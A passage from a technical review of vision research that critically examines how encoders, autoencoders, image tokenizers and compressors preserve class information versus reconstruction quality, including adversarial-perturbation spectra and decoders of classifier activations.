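| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

SigLIP and CLIP, which learn from captions, kept less of this information than the two DINO encoders. But because the probes were trained on filtered images, their accuracies measure what information is available rather than what a classifier uses, as do those of the retraining experiments.

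The amount of detail also changes within an encoder. DINOv2 summarizes an image in a single token, a list of numbers that classifiers often take as input. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that this step makes every frequency band harder to read with a linear probe, by more than the smaller number of values would explain. The coarse and middle bands lose the most, so the last layers of a network do not always discard fine detail first.

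A large encoder may use other features even in a task where fine detail is known to be informative. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars argued that networks separate real faces from artificial ones by fine differences that people can't see. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) tested DINOv3 on images from ten diffusion generators and found that the encoder depended more on low frequencies and the overall arrangement of the picture. The two studies used different generators and networks, and either could explain why their findings differ.

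### Adversarial perturbations by frequency

An adversarial perturbation shows which small changes affect a network most. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured the spatial frequencies of such perturbations for a set of convolutional networks. In every network, the perturbation had little power at coarse scales and more at finer ones. Part of this rise occurs because an image contains many more fine waves than coarse ones, so even a perturbation spread evenly over all the waves would show a rise.

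Some of the networks were trained to match recordings of human brain activity, which made them more robust. Their perturbations had less power between 56 and 112 cycles per image than those of the other networks, and more between 28 and 56. Across the networks, the rank correlation between robustness and power in the 28 to 56 band was 0.98.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies caused the robustness. They trained new networks to depend on a chosen band by scrambling the other bands in 30% or 50% of the training images. Networks trained to depend on 28 to 56 cycles became less robust than ordinary ones, despite the near-perfect correlation. Training networks to depend on coarse patterns made them slightly more robust, even though it changed the perturbations far more than the brain recordings had. A feature's robustness therefore depends on more than its spatial frequency.

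### Adversarial perturbations by principal component

*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) cites an early result by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who rescaled the principal components to equal variance and found that adversarial images vary more than ordinary ones along the later components, which had low variance before rescaling. Almost any perturbation would have this effect. For example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 doubles the variance of a component whose own standard deviation is 1, but raises the variance of a component with a standard deviation of 50 by only 0.04%.

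In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) estimated the smallest perturbation of each image that changes the network's answer, then measured how much of it lies along each of the dataset's principal components. Mouton tested small convolutional networks, three for each of four image collections, with 10,000 images per network. The last column below gives a comparison for CIFAR-10, based on the component variances that Prach and Lampert reported.

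| Components | Share of pixel variance | Share of perturbation | Share of all components (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | under 1% | about 0.5% |
| Middle | 29% | about 20–60% | at least 16% |
| Lowest | 1% | about 40–80% | at most 83% |

The lowest components hold much of the perturbation only because there are so many of them. A perturbation spread evenly over all the components would put about as much or more in the lowest group, and a similarly tiny share in the top group. The average middle component contributes more than the average component in either of the other groups.

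Mouton adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which gives more weight to large groups of small changes than measuring energy would. If one component changes by 10 and a hundred others change by 1 each, the hundred account for 91% of the total size but only 50% of the energy. The lowest group's share would probably be smaller if measured by energy.

The linear theory may explain the peak in the middle. Features on low-variance components are easier to reverse but slower to learn, and Prach and Lampert found less class information in the last components. Mouton did not test this explanation.

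A perturbation is also a poor guide to what decides the label of an ordinary image. As in the linear case, the label depends on both how much images vary along each component and how sensitive the network is to it. On CIFAR-10, the typical deviation along one of the first 16 components is about 76 times as large as along one of the last 2,560. If the network were equally sensitive to both, the component from the first 16 would have about 76 times the influence. The top components can therefore have the most influence on the labels of ordinary images even when an attack barely changes them.

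Another of Mouton's results suggests that the top components matter. When Mouton allowed changes only along them, the smallest change that altered the label was visible, such as a different colour or a blacked-out part of the object. The size of this change predicted which networks would do well on new images much better than the size of the smallest unrestricted change did.

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, came closer to a removal test. They removed the weakest principal components from ImageNet images one at a time, and recorded when the network's prediction changed and how confident it was at that point. Using these two measurements, they distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones with about 93% accuracy, across three networks and three kinds of attack. But they computed the components from the rows of each image,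 so the components describe variation within a picture. The result therefore doesn't show how a network uses directions along which a dataset's images hardly differ.

Tanner and colleagues used adversarial training on real data to protect the principal components equally, in proportion to their variance, or in inverse proportion to it. Equal and inverse protection both worked well. This agrees with Mouton's finding that the vulnerable directions lie mostly outside the top group, but it doesn't show that the lowest-variance directions are the most vulnerable.

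### How far the three properties overlap

Texture and high-frequency detail overlap a great deal in photographs, as the effect of blurring on OpenCLIP shows, but edges and small parts are also fine detail. Burgert and colleagues measured a Gaussian blur that removed about 65% of the texture and about 34% of the edge structure. A fall in accuracy after blurring could therefore come from either loss, and for the ResNet-50 with basic training, the loss of local shape may well matter more.

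The power law links high frequency to low variance, but the link is looser than the law might suggest. When Wang, Wu and colleagues split images by singular value instead of frequency, separating the strongest patterns from the weakest, they found far fewer images in which the network followed the weak part. Mouton's perturbations also peak in the middle components instead of continuing to rise as the variance falls.

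Texture and non-robust features overlap least. Kim and colleagues used newer test images to compare 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one, and found no significant change in their preference between shape and texture. If texture were mostly non-robust, adversarial training should have pushed the networks towards shape. Tests with the original cue-conflict images do show that shift, so the conclusion depends on whether the newer images are the better measure.

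Classifiers can use textures that people can see, such as fur, elephant skin and rows of crops, so evidence that a classifier uses texture doesn't on its own show that it relies on features people can't see. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20%. The network needed surface detail that people could do without, though people could still see that the detail was gone. For patterns that are hard to see, the most direct evidence from ordinary photographs is the set of eight CIFAR-10 images, which shows that a network can follow such a pattern but not how often it does.

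## Experiments on autoencoders and image compressors: equal error, unequal content

An autoencoder's code can reveal the class of an image even when the picture rebuilt from that code does not. Suppose two autoencoders, A and B, compress the two-number images from the linear proofs, where only the small second number depends on the class. A stores only the first number. B stores both, but its decoder uses only the first and fills in zero for the second. Both produce the same pictures with the same error of 0.0104, and nobody could determine the class from those pictures. Yet a classifier given B's code would almost never be wrong, while one given A's code could only guess.

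A decoder can't add class information that the code lacks. Classification can still be more accurate from the decoded picture than from its code, because researchers test codes with small probes, which pick up only information that is easy to extract.

### Paired autoencoders with and without a label signal

Balestriero and LeCun made this kind of comparison by training pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In each pair, one autoencoder learned only to minimize squared error. The other had the same settings plus a linear classifier attached to its code, and its training loss included the classifier's error.

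The two kinds of autoencoder could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, and their reconstructions looked equally good. But at a given error, the accuracy of a classifier given the code ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The gap appeared at every code length tested. It also appeared with a nonlinear probe, which suggests that the label signal did more than rearrange information already in the code into a form that a linear probe could use.

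Balestriero and LeCun attribute the result to the low variance of the directions that help classification. Another, simpler reason may be that identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits, far fewer than a photograph needs, so an encoder can store the label with almost no loss of other information.

They measured accuracy on the codes, not on the rebuilt pictures. The decoder may not have used whatever the label signal added to the codes, as in the two-number example, so the experiment doesn't show whether one set of pictures was more useful to a classifier than the other.

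### The order in which autoencoders learn

The lower accuracy of the autoencoders trained without labels may depend partly on when training stopped. Balestriero and LeCun took reconstructions of the training images at successive stages of training and projected them onto the principal components of the original images. They found that the autoencoders learned the top subspace first, and learned the bottom subspace only if training continued long enough.

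The pictures can therefore look finished while still missing the low-variance directions. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, need such long training. On ImageNet, classification accuracy from the autoencoders' codes was still rising after 1,600 passes through the data.

These measurements show which directions appear in the pictures, and when. The claim that the late directions matter most for accuracy is based on separate experiments with classifiers trained on each subspace. In those experiments, the bottom subspace had many more components, which gave it an advantage.

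### Hundreds of masked autoencoders

Ghandikota took the comparison much further in a 2026 senior thesis at Brown University, training 586 masked autoencoders on Imagenette. Each one saw a quarter of the patches in an image and learned to predict the pixels of the rest. The runs combined two sizes of encoder with five decoders, ranging from a single linear layer to small transformers. The loss had two parts:

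loss = squared error + α · label error

Ghandikota varied α from −1 to 1. A positive α rewards the encoder for making the class easy to predict, and a negative α for making it hard to predict.

For each of the ten combinations of encoder and decoder, Ghandikota grouped results with nearly equal squared error and compared the highest and lowest accuracy within groups. The differences ranged from 55.6 to 64.9 percentage points. The rank correlation between error and accuracy, which would be −1 if lower error always came with higher accuracy, ranged from −0.22 to +0.19. A smaller set of runs on 100 ImageNet classes gave differences of about 50 to 60 points and similarly weak correlations.

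These results show how much accuracy can vary at one level of error, but not how much it usually does, because the label term caused most of the variation. Accuracy was about 73% to 75% at the positive end of the range of α, and about 9% to 11%, the level of guessing, both at the negative end and at zero. Ordinary masked autoencoders have no label term, so comparing them might have shown a far smaller spread.

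The accuracy at α = 0 is also suspiciously low. Balestriero and LeCun quote 70% for a masked autoencoder on the thousand classes of ImageNet without fine-tuning, though that network trained on far more images. Ghandikota computed the label error with a linear probe trained together with the encoder. If the reported accuracies came from the same probe, it was untrained when α was zero, so its score can't be used to judge the code.

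This would also explain why accuracy jumped as soon as α was positive. Ghandikota used the optimizer Adam, which rescales gradients, so even a tiny α could train the probe at nearly full speed. The critical value of 0.00005 that Ghandikota reports is just the midpoint between zero and the smallest positive α in the main experiment.

Another weakness of the correlations is that they pool checkpoints from all values of α, with more than 17,000 checkpoints for one combination. Error and accuracy could be closely related among runs with the same α and still look unrelated in the pooled data.

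The simple decoder did not make squared error a better guide to accuracy. At nearly equal error, the difference for the smaller encoder was 63.5 points with the linear decoder and 62.9 to 63.9 with the others. Ghandikota recommends a simple decoder when accuracy matters because the differences, summed over all levels of error, were 7 to 14 times smaller with a linear decoder, but that sum also depends on how wide a range of errors the runs cover.

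### Codes and pictures from image tokenizers

An image tokenizer compresses images into codes, called tokens, that a generative model learns to produce. The tokenizer's decoder then turns the model's tokens into pictures. Tokenizers differ in what they preserve, and a test on galaxies shows that the tokenizer that produces better pictures can have the less useful code.

*The Galaxy's Guide to the Tokenizer* (Sanjaripour, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared four tokenizers on telescope images. One of them, JetFormer, uses an invertible network, which in principle loses no information. Another, VQ-VAE, represents each image patch with one of 512 codebook entries. The average PSNR was 31.1 decibels for JetFormer and 23.6 for VQ-VAE, which corresponds to nearly six times as much squared error for VQ-VAE.

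To test the codes, they trained the same kind of transformer on each tokenizer's output and used linear probes on its activations to predict properties of the galaxies. They tested the pictures by passing them through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and probing its activations. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each property that the probes predicted.

| Property | JetFormer code | VQ-VAE code | Original image | JetFormer picture | VQ-VAE picture |
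|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift (from spectra) | 80 | 85 | 81 | 80 | 78 |
| Star formation relative to mass | 47 | 57 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
| Mass of stars | 59 | 67 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Smoothness | 49 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Presence of a disc | 42 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 45 |
| Tightly wound spiral arms | 37 | 49 | 46 | 39 | 33 |

Choosing by PSNR would favor JetFormer, which has the better pictures, even though VQ-VAE has the more useful code for every property in the table. The code and picture columns aren't directly comparable, because the activations come from different networks. The VQ-VAE code scores higher than the original image on several properties, but it can't contain information that the image lacks.

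JetFormer's pictures match the originals closely on most properties, so its tokens must contain information about those properties. Sanjaripour and colleagues conclude that this information is too scattered in the code for simple probes to recover. The transformer may also have lost some of it, since the probes read its middle layer, not the tokens.

The VQ-VAE pictures lost some properties much more than others, and their PSNR of 23.6 decibels does not show which. With a small nonlinear probe, the scores for two measures of colour were only 2 points below those for the original images. The score for whether a galaxy appears edge-on fell by 11 points, and the score for tightly wound arms fell by 10.

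Turning a continuous code into discrete tokens doesn't have to remove class information. Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?*, trained linear probes on codes from twelve medical datasets before and after this step. Six of the eight discrete methods showed no detectable loss. The other two, which round each number in the code separately, lost about 0.02 to 0.05 on scores such as accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

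The figures reported by Bubeck and colleagues only partly support their description of usefulness for classification as largely separate from reconstruction quality. The two methods that lost class information also had the lowest PSNR of the eight at every level of compression. At the middle level, they scored 24.0 and 27.7 decibels, compared with 34.0 to 37.1 for the other six. In addition, the probe comparison measures only the effect of the rounding step, so it doesn't show how much class information the encoder had already discarded.

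The decoded image may not show all the information in the code. In *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term token neglect for cases where changing a token hardly changes the decoded image. To prevent this, they train a second network to recover the tokens from the decoded image, and penalize the decoder when that network fails. This forces the image to depend on the whole code, but the network might recover a token from a pattern too faint for a person to see.

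### Compressed faces and JPEG files

Face recognition is a direct test of compressed pictures because the matching network stays fixed and receives only the codec's reconstruction. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face photographs to 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. They work for Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, and one of the codecs they tested is their own, trained to preserve identity as well as appearance.

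The table compares their more accurate version with JPEG-AI, a learned codec. Similarity measures how closely the matcher's descriptions of the original and rebuilt faces agree, with a maximum of 1. The similarity figures are for 1,024-byte files.

| Codec | PSNR | Similarity, 224-pixel images | Similarity, 112-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-AI | 33.3 dB | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Hurtik and Sochor's codec | 28.6 dB | 0.947 | 0.948 |

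The second codec has about three times the squared error of the first, but which codec preserves identity better depends on image size. On a set of everyday photographs, the matcher, set to accept one false match in 10,000, wrongly rejected about 2.9% of true matches with either codec.

A codec trained with the help of a matcher might produce images that suit only that matcher, so Hurtik and Sochor tested theirs with a matcher not used in training. With images compressed to 512 bytes, this matcher wrongly rejected 0.92% of true matches for their codec and 2.55% for WebP, a common image format. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one network, though all the matchers may share some biases.

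They also compressed faces containing adversarial perturbations. At 1,024 bytes, the older format JPEG 2000 removed the perturbations best but preserved identity worst. Their own codec, which preserved identity best in 112-pixel images, removed the perturbations least. The faint patterns that help a matcher may resemble those an attacker adds, which would explain these results, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

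The same trade-off between pixel accuracy and task performance appears outside face recognition. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) adapts JPEG to the network that will receive the image. At equal file size, which doesn't mean equal squared error, the adapted version keeps more edges and other fine detail than default JPEG. In two ImageNet examples, a small classifier labels the adapted version correctly but mislabels the default one. Two examples can't show how common this effect is, but the paper also reports consistent gains across its datasets and models.

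*TaskTok* (2026) repairs damaged images for use in classification, object detection and segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. It improves performance on these tasks but does not always achieve the best PSNR. Like the face codec, it shows that an image with lower error can be less useful.

### When error and accuracy improve together

A compressor that stores more information usually improves both scores. Paul, Bansal and Goldstein (2026), in *ChannelTok*, built a tokenizer whose tokens run from coarse to fine, so that the decoder can work with only the first few. They rebuilt the ImageNet validation images from different numbers of tokens and classified the results with a pretrained DINOv2 network. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens, while PSNR rose as follows:

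| Tokens | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 15.72 | 16.90 | 18.17 | 19.05 | 19.56 |

Going from 32 to 512 tokens cuts the squared error by more than half. Even the lowest squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 27 units per pixel value on the 8-bit scale, more than three times the size of the low-variance signals that Prach and Lampert's network learned from. The gain in accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from coarser content, which does lower the squared error when it is reconstructed well.

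This agreement is consistent with the results from the paired autoencoders. Paul and colleagues compared one tokenizer at different budgets, where each extra token can improve both the pixels and the class information. The paired autoencoders had the same code length and error, and differed only in what the training loss rewarded. PSNR can therefore be a good guide to the right budget for one compressor even if it is a poor way to choose between two.

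Much of the information about the class is also coarse enough to survive a blurry reconstruction. In *The Prism Hypothesis*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed the higher spatial frequencies from images and tested how well CLIP and SigLIP2 matched them to short captions. With a cutoff at 0.05 of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, the correct match came first about 23% of the time. This rose to about 58% at a cutoff of 0.10 and came close to the result for full images at 0.3 to 0.4.

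The experiment shows only that these encoders can do the task without the higher frequencies. Fan and colleagues infer that those frequencies are largely unrelated to meaning, but in the earlier tests with high frequencies alone, linear probes still recovered much of the class information.

A code can support both recognition and reconstruction if it is trained for both. DINOv2's activations are good for recognition, but decoders trained on them tend to distort faces and lettering. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained the encoder to lower the pixel error while preserving the content of its original output. The new code reached a PSNR of 28.8 decibels, compared with 26.2 for a standard autoencoder built for image generation.

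Zhang and colleagues report that the retrained encoder also still performed well on image understanding, even when paired with a language model that had no further training. This result fits Balestriero and LeCun's point about codes with enough capacity.

For the compressed faces, how well PSNR predicted the matcher's errors depended on how degraded the images were. Hurtik and Sochor found that every image-quality measure they tried predicted those errors at 512 bytes, where several codecs failed badly. At 1,024 bytes, the rank correlation between PSNR and matching error across twelve codecs was only −0.45, which was not statistically significant. It strengthened to −0.82 when they left out two neural codecs whose results they considered distorted by incomplete test coverage.

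Matching error was also much lower at the larger file size, so there was less of it to predict. Hurtik and Sochor measured it at the setting where the matcher accepts impostors as often as it rejects true matches. With 112-pixel images and one of the main matchers, the error for ordinary JPEG fell from 33.4% at 512 bytes to 0.25% at 1,024, and the errors for all the modern codecs were below 0.35%. Once a codec has preserved enough of the face for matching, reducing squared error further can hardly improve the result.

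## Experiments on decoders of a classifier's activations

A classifier, unlike an autoencoder, is trained without a decoder, so researchers who want to turn its activations back into an image can use only the information those activations happen to retain. They either search for an image that produces the same activations or train a decoder to predict the original pixels.

### Searching for an image or training a decoder

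Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to minimize

‖Φ(x) − φ‖² + λ · R(x)

φ is the given activations, and Φ(x) is the activations that the image x produces. R(x) is an image prior, a penalty for looking unlike a photograph, and λ sets its strength. One part of the penalty keeps pixel values within their usual range, and another discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. The formula depends on the original photograph only through its activations, φ.

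Dosovitskiy and Brox instead train their decoder by comparing pixels, without checking which activations its output would produce. Training takes a long time, but the trained decoder needs about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

The search tends to give sharper images with a higher pixel error. An ideal squared-error decoder returns the average of all the images that fit the activations, while the search returns just one of them, with crisp details that may be in the wrong place. In the stripe example, a search would find full-contrast stripes with the correct orientation but an arbitrary position, which have a higher squared error than flat grey.

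Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the two methods on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For the lower layers, the search gave somewhat sharper images but a much higher error, because the colours and small details didn't match the original. For the higher layers, it lost colour and position completely. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the last layers, they got several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes.

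The decoder recovered colour from the same layers, so their activations must contain some information about colour. As in the experiment with edge features, the decoder had probably learned from its training photographs which colours are likely. The simple prior used in the search does not include this information.

The search has an advantage in preserving the classifier's decision. When the activations match closely enough, the later layers compute nearly the same numbers and usually give the same answer. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch as a share of the typical distance between two photographs' activations. It averaged 8.5% over 100 photographs for AlexNet's last layer. A weaker prior reduced it to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled photographs. An image can therefore reproduce a layer's activations closely and still show a person almost nothing of the original.

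Mahendran and Vedaldi also noticed that the images from the deepest layers contained little detail, and inferred that the network keeps only a sketch of each object. But their prior penalises fine detail, and they made it a hundred times stronger for those layers than for the first few, so it may account for some of the missing detail.

Later methods use much better priors. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a diffusion model and requires the image to match a classifier's logits, the scores it computes just before turning them into probabilities. From 40 logits, one for each attribute of a face, it produced faces whose attributes agreed with those of the originals 92.3% of the time. Most errors were in attributes such as high cheekbones, where the classifier was also less certain. Each generated face is one of many that would fit the same logits.

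*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) applies trained decoders to newer networks. It trains a separate inverse for each main module of several vision transformers and of DETR, an object detector.

### Colour and position in AlexNet's last layer

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The images decoded from the convolutional layers look very similar to the originals, but they lose more fine detail the deeper the layer. The reconstruction error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even the 1,000 class scores of the last layer are enough to decode a blurry image with the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places, which keeps the error fairly low.

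To find out how much of the loss came from training AlexNet to classify, they also trained autoencoders with the same architecture, letting the encoder's weights change. These reconstructed images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. The layer can therefore encode nearly the whole image, and the poorer reconstructions from the AlexNet trained to classify reflect what its training preserved and how easily a decoder can recover it.

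Dosovitskiy and Brox then tested which class scores the decoded image depends on. They took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue copies, and decoded the scores for each. The decoded images had the correct colours. They also decoded the scores with all but the five largest set to zero, and with only the five largest set to zero. Removing the five largest hardly changed the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that most of this layer's information about the image is in the small scores of classes the network did not choose.

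The five largest scores are those of the network's answer and its closest alternatives. The decoded image depends little on these scores and looks nearly the same when the winning class's score is deleted.

The picture may still contain information about the class. A photograph of an apple probably also raises the scores for other fruit, so the remaining 995 scores can indicate what kind of object it shows. The evidence also comes from only a few pictures, and scores with five entries set to zero differ from anything in the decoder's training data.

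The exact strength of the activations can also have little effect on the decoded image. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the non-zero activations in the first fully connected layer with a single value, and the decoded images hardly changed. Earlier research had found that activations simplified this way also still work well for classification, so this result, unlike the one from deleting scores, doesn't show that decoding and classification depend on different information.

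### Sharp images from logits

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues obtained much sharper images from logits by training a decoder without squared error (*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, 2021). Their decoder turns the 1,000 logits and random noise into a 64-by-64-pixel image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real photographs and to detect whether an image fits its logits. The decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and as fitting their logits. Researchers also call this adversarial training, but it doesn't involve adversarial perturbations.

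They decoded the logits of three ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and an ordinary Inception-V3. The decoded images mostly had the right colours, textures and backgrounds, but they often differed from the originals in the exact positions of objects, how many there were, and whether they faced left or right. Decoding the same logits with new noise slightly changed the objects' shape, pose, size and position, and these changes were larger for the ordinary ResNet than for the robust one.

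Four people compared decoded images with 64 originals. They judged the image decoded from the robust ResNet closer to the original than the one from the ordinary ResNet in 76.5% of comparisons. In 87.5% of comparisons, they also preferred the new decoder's images to those from an earlier decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which combined pixel error with other losses.

Even when the classifier mislabelled an object, the decoded image showed what was really in the photograph and did not drift towards the wrong class. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the network represents these images well and errs because it draws the boundaries between classes badly.

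That explanation doesn't quite fit the logits, because there is no further boundary to learn. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, which for a misclassified photograph is the wrong class. A more direct explanation is that the decoded image depends mostly on the other logits, as it did with AlexNet.

A decoded image can also change when the classifier's decision doesn't. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but when Teterwak and colleagues did this with the robust network, the contrast and sharpness of the decoded images changed. In one hockey scene, three players gradually merged into one.

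### Feeding the decoded images back to the classifier

Teterwak and colleagues also ran a re-classification test on 500 images from 50 ImageNet classes. They gave each decoded image to the classifier whose logits had produced it, and recorded how often the classifier predicted the same class as it had for the original image.

| Classifier | Original classified correctly | Original misclassified |
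|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

Agreement by chance would be very rare with 1,000 possible answers, so the decoded images preserve much of what the classifiers respond to. The decoded images looked right, but even for correctly classified photographs, about half the answers changed. A changed answer can have several causes, including the unfamiliar look of a decoded image.

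Agreement is much lower for originals that the classifier got wrong, even though the two groups of pictures looked equally good. This may be because a classifier's top class usually has a smaller lead when the prediction is wrong, so a smaller change to the image can alter the prediction. Agreement would then be lower even if the decoder preserved the same features in both groups.

The difference between the two networks is less certain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the decoder preserves the robust network's features better. The difference for correctly classified photographs was 4.7 percentage points, which would be only about one and a half standard errors even if all 500 photographs had been in that group, treating the two results as independent. The difference for misclassified photographs was in the same direction, but there were fewer than 500 of them too.

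The test shows that a decoder trained to produce realistic images that fit the logits can lose the classifier's answer too. This decoder had no squared-error term, so the test can't show how much squared error contributes to losing the answer.

### When the decoded image follows the mistake

One example from Teterwak and colleagues suggests the opposite. They perturbed photographs so that both the robust and the ordinary ResNet misclassified them, then decoded the logits. The images decoded from the robust network were about as faithful as those of other misclassified photographs. When they decoded the ordinary network's logits for a perturbed fire engine, the image had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

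Here a person could tell from the decoded image that the network's response had changed, but not from the perturbed photograph alone, which still showed a fire engine. The decoded image showed a different vehicle, not the pattern that caused the change, so someone who took it literally might have concluded that the colour or shape in the photograph had misled the network.

A squared-error decoder gave a similar result without an attack. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (2020) compares two sandals from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The classifier recognised one and misclassified the other. In images decoded from the third-to-last layer, the recognised sandal still had the dark holes between its straps, but the misclassified one had lost them.

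The holes are dark, easily visible areas, and omitting them noticeably increases the squared error. If the activations had clearly encoded their positions, the decoder would probably have drawn them. A decoded image is therefore more likely to reveal a mistake when the network has lost something conspicuous than when it has responded to a faint pattern. But these are single examples and don't show how often either case occurs.

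### Re-classification with newer networks

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) ran a much larger test with a diffusion model as the decoder. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers: ResNet50, the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt, and the vision transformer SwinV2. They took the activations from just before the final pooling step, which at that point still form a grid covering the image. For ResNet50, the grid is 7 by 7, with 2,048 numbers at each position.

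Pooling averages the activations over the grid. For each network, Neukirch and colleagues trained one decoder on the full grid and another on the averages. The table shows how often the classifier's first choice was the same for the decoded image as for the original.

| Classifier | Decoded from the full grid | Decoded from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
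| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Decoding from the averages shows most clearly that a decoder can lose information that determines the classifier's decision. ResNet50's last layer receives only these 2,048 averages, so they completely determine its answer. Yet when ResNet50 classified the images decoded from them, its answer changed 78% of the time. Neukirch and colleagues consider images decoded from averages unreliable for studying a network.

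They also gave each network's decoded images to the other two. ResNet50 repeated its original answer for 77% of the images decoded from SwinV2's activations, but for only 63% of those decoded from its own. If agreement depended mainly on preserving the particular features ResNet50 had used, images decoded from its own activations should have led it to repeat its answer more often.

A more plausible explanation is that SwinV2's activations yield a more complete image, from which any good classifier can recognise the object. Neukirch and colleagues found that images decoded from SwinV2 and ConvNeXt matched the originals' colours and textures much better than those from ResNet50. Agreement therefore shows that a decoded image contains enough evidence for the same answer, but not that the network relied on that evidence in the original.

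### One picture, many possible activations

Different activations can produce the same picture, so even a perfect-looking reconstruction doesn't show which activations it came from. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the activations of 64 photographs and then searched for images that would produce the noisy activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, they could add enough noise to lower the correlation between the noisy and original activations to 0.3 and still recover an image whose pixels correlated above 0.9 with the original's. Lower layers of DINOv2 and CLIP gave similar results.

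Very different activations can therefore produce nearly the same picture. The classifier's later layers might give different answers for them, and a viewer couldn't tell from the picture which answer to expect. Onoo and colleagues measured how well they could recover the pixels but didn't check whether the answers changed, so this is only a possibility for their examples.

They also compared eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly with eight that it got wrong. The activations of the correctly classified photographs tolerated more noise before the decoded picture degraded, especially in the later layers. A misclassified photograph can still decode faithfully, but its decoding may be less robust to noise. Sixteen photographs are too few to say how general this is.

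### Reconstruction quality as a measure of information

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained squared-error decoders on 115,000 photographs to work with current encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and DINOv2. Before decoding, they rescaled the activation vectors at all image positions to the same length, which removed unusually large values but also discarded any information in the vectors' original lengths.

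Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learns only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, to predict hidden parts of its input, and to produce consistent outputs for different versions of an image. The images they decoded from SigLIP2 were better at all four resolutions tested. They attribute this to the additional training tasks, though SigLIP2 also learned from captions in many languages and SigLIP only from English ones.

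They measured how similar the CLIP or SigLIP2 encoding of each decoded image was to that of the original, rather than measuring pixel error. Images decoded from SigLIP2 activations scored higher with either encoder, so their advantage isn't just due to SigLIP2 giving higher scores to images made from its own activations.

A score of this kind can detect the loss of a pattern that contributes little to squared error, if the judge is sensitive to that pattern. But the decoder was trained only to reduce squared error, so scoring its output this way doesn't make it reproduce the pattern. Both judges may also be insensitive to patterns that another classifier uses.

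Allakhverdov and colleagues use reconstruction quality to measure the information in a classifier's activations. This measure is better evidence that a detail is present in the activations than that it is absent. The decoder receives only a photograph's activations, so if it correctly reproduces a detail it could not have guessed, such as the colour of a particular car, the activations must have contained that detail.

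A missing detail is much weaker evidence, because the decoder may be inadequate or may have averaged the detail away. *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2017) warned that reconstruction error depends on the decoder as well as the code, so a bad decoder can hide good features. It also describes the opposite case, where a code that merely copies the image has zero reconstruction error but is no more useful to a classifier than the pixels.

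Allakhverdov and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder can discard information and that a decoder may fail on activations unlike those it was trained on. The code that gives the better reconstruction can also be the one with less information about the class, as in the two-number example.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, found a similar mismatch in real networks. They trained a squared-error decoder to reconstruct images from one layer of a classifier, and then an autoencoder of the same architecture whose encoder was also trained for reconstruction. The autoencoder's images were closer to the originals, but new classifiers trained on them did worse than those trained on the images decoded from the original classifier's activations.

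The autoencoder's code preserved more information, as measured by reconstruction quality, but its images were less useful for identifying the class. The result also suggests that squared-error decoders don't always remove the class signal. Classification training can make that signal prominent enough in the activations for some of it to reach the decoded image. As in other retraining experiments, the new classifiers might have used different patterns from the original one.

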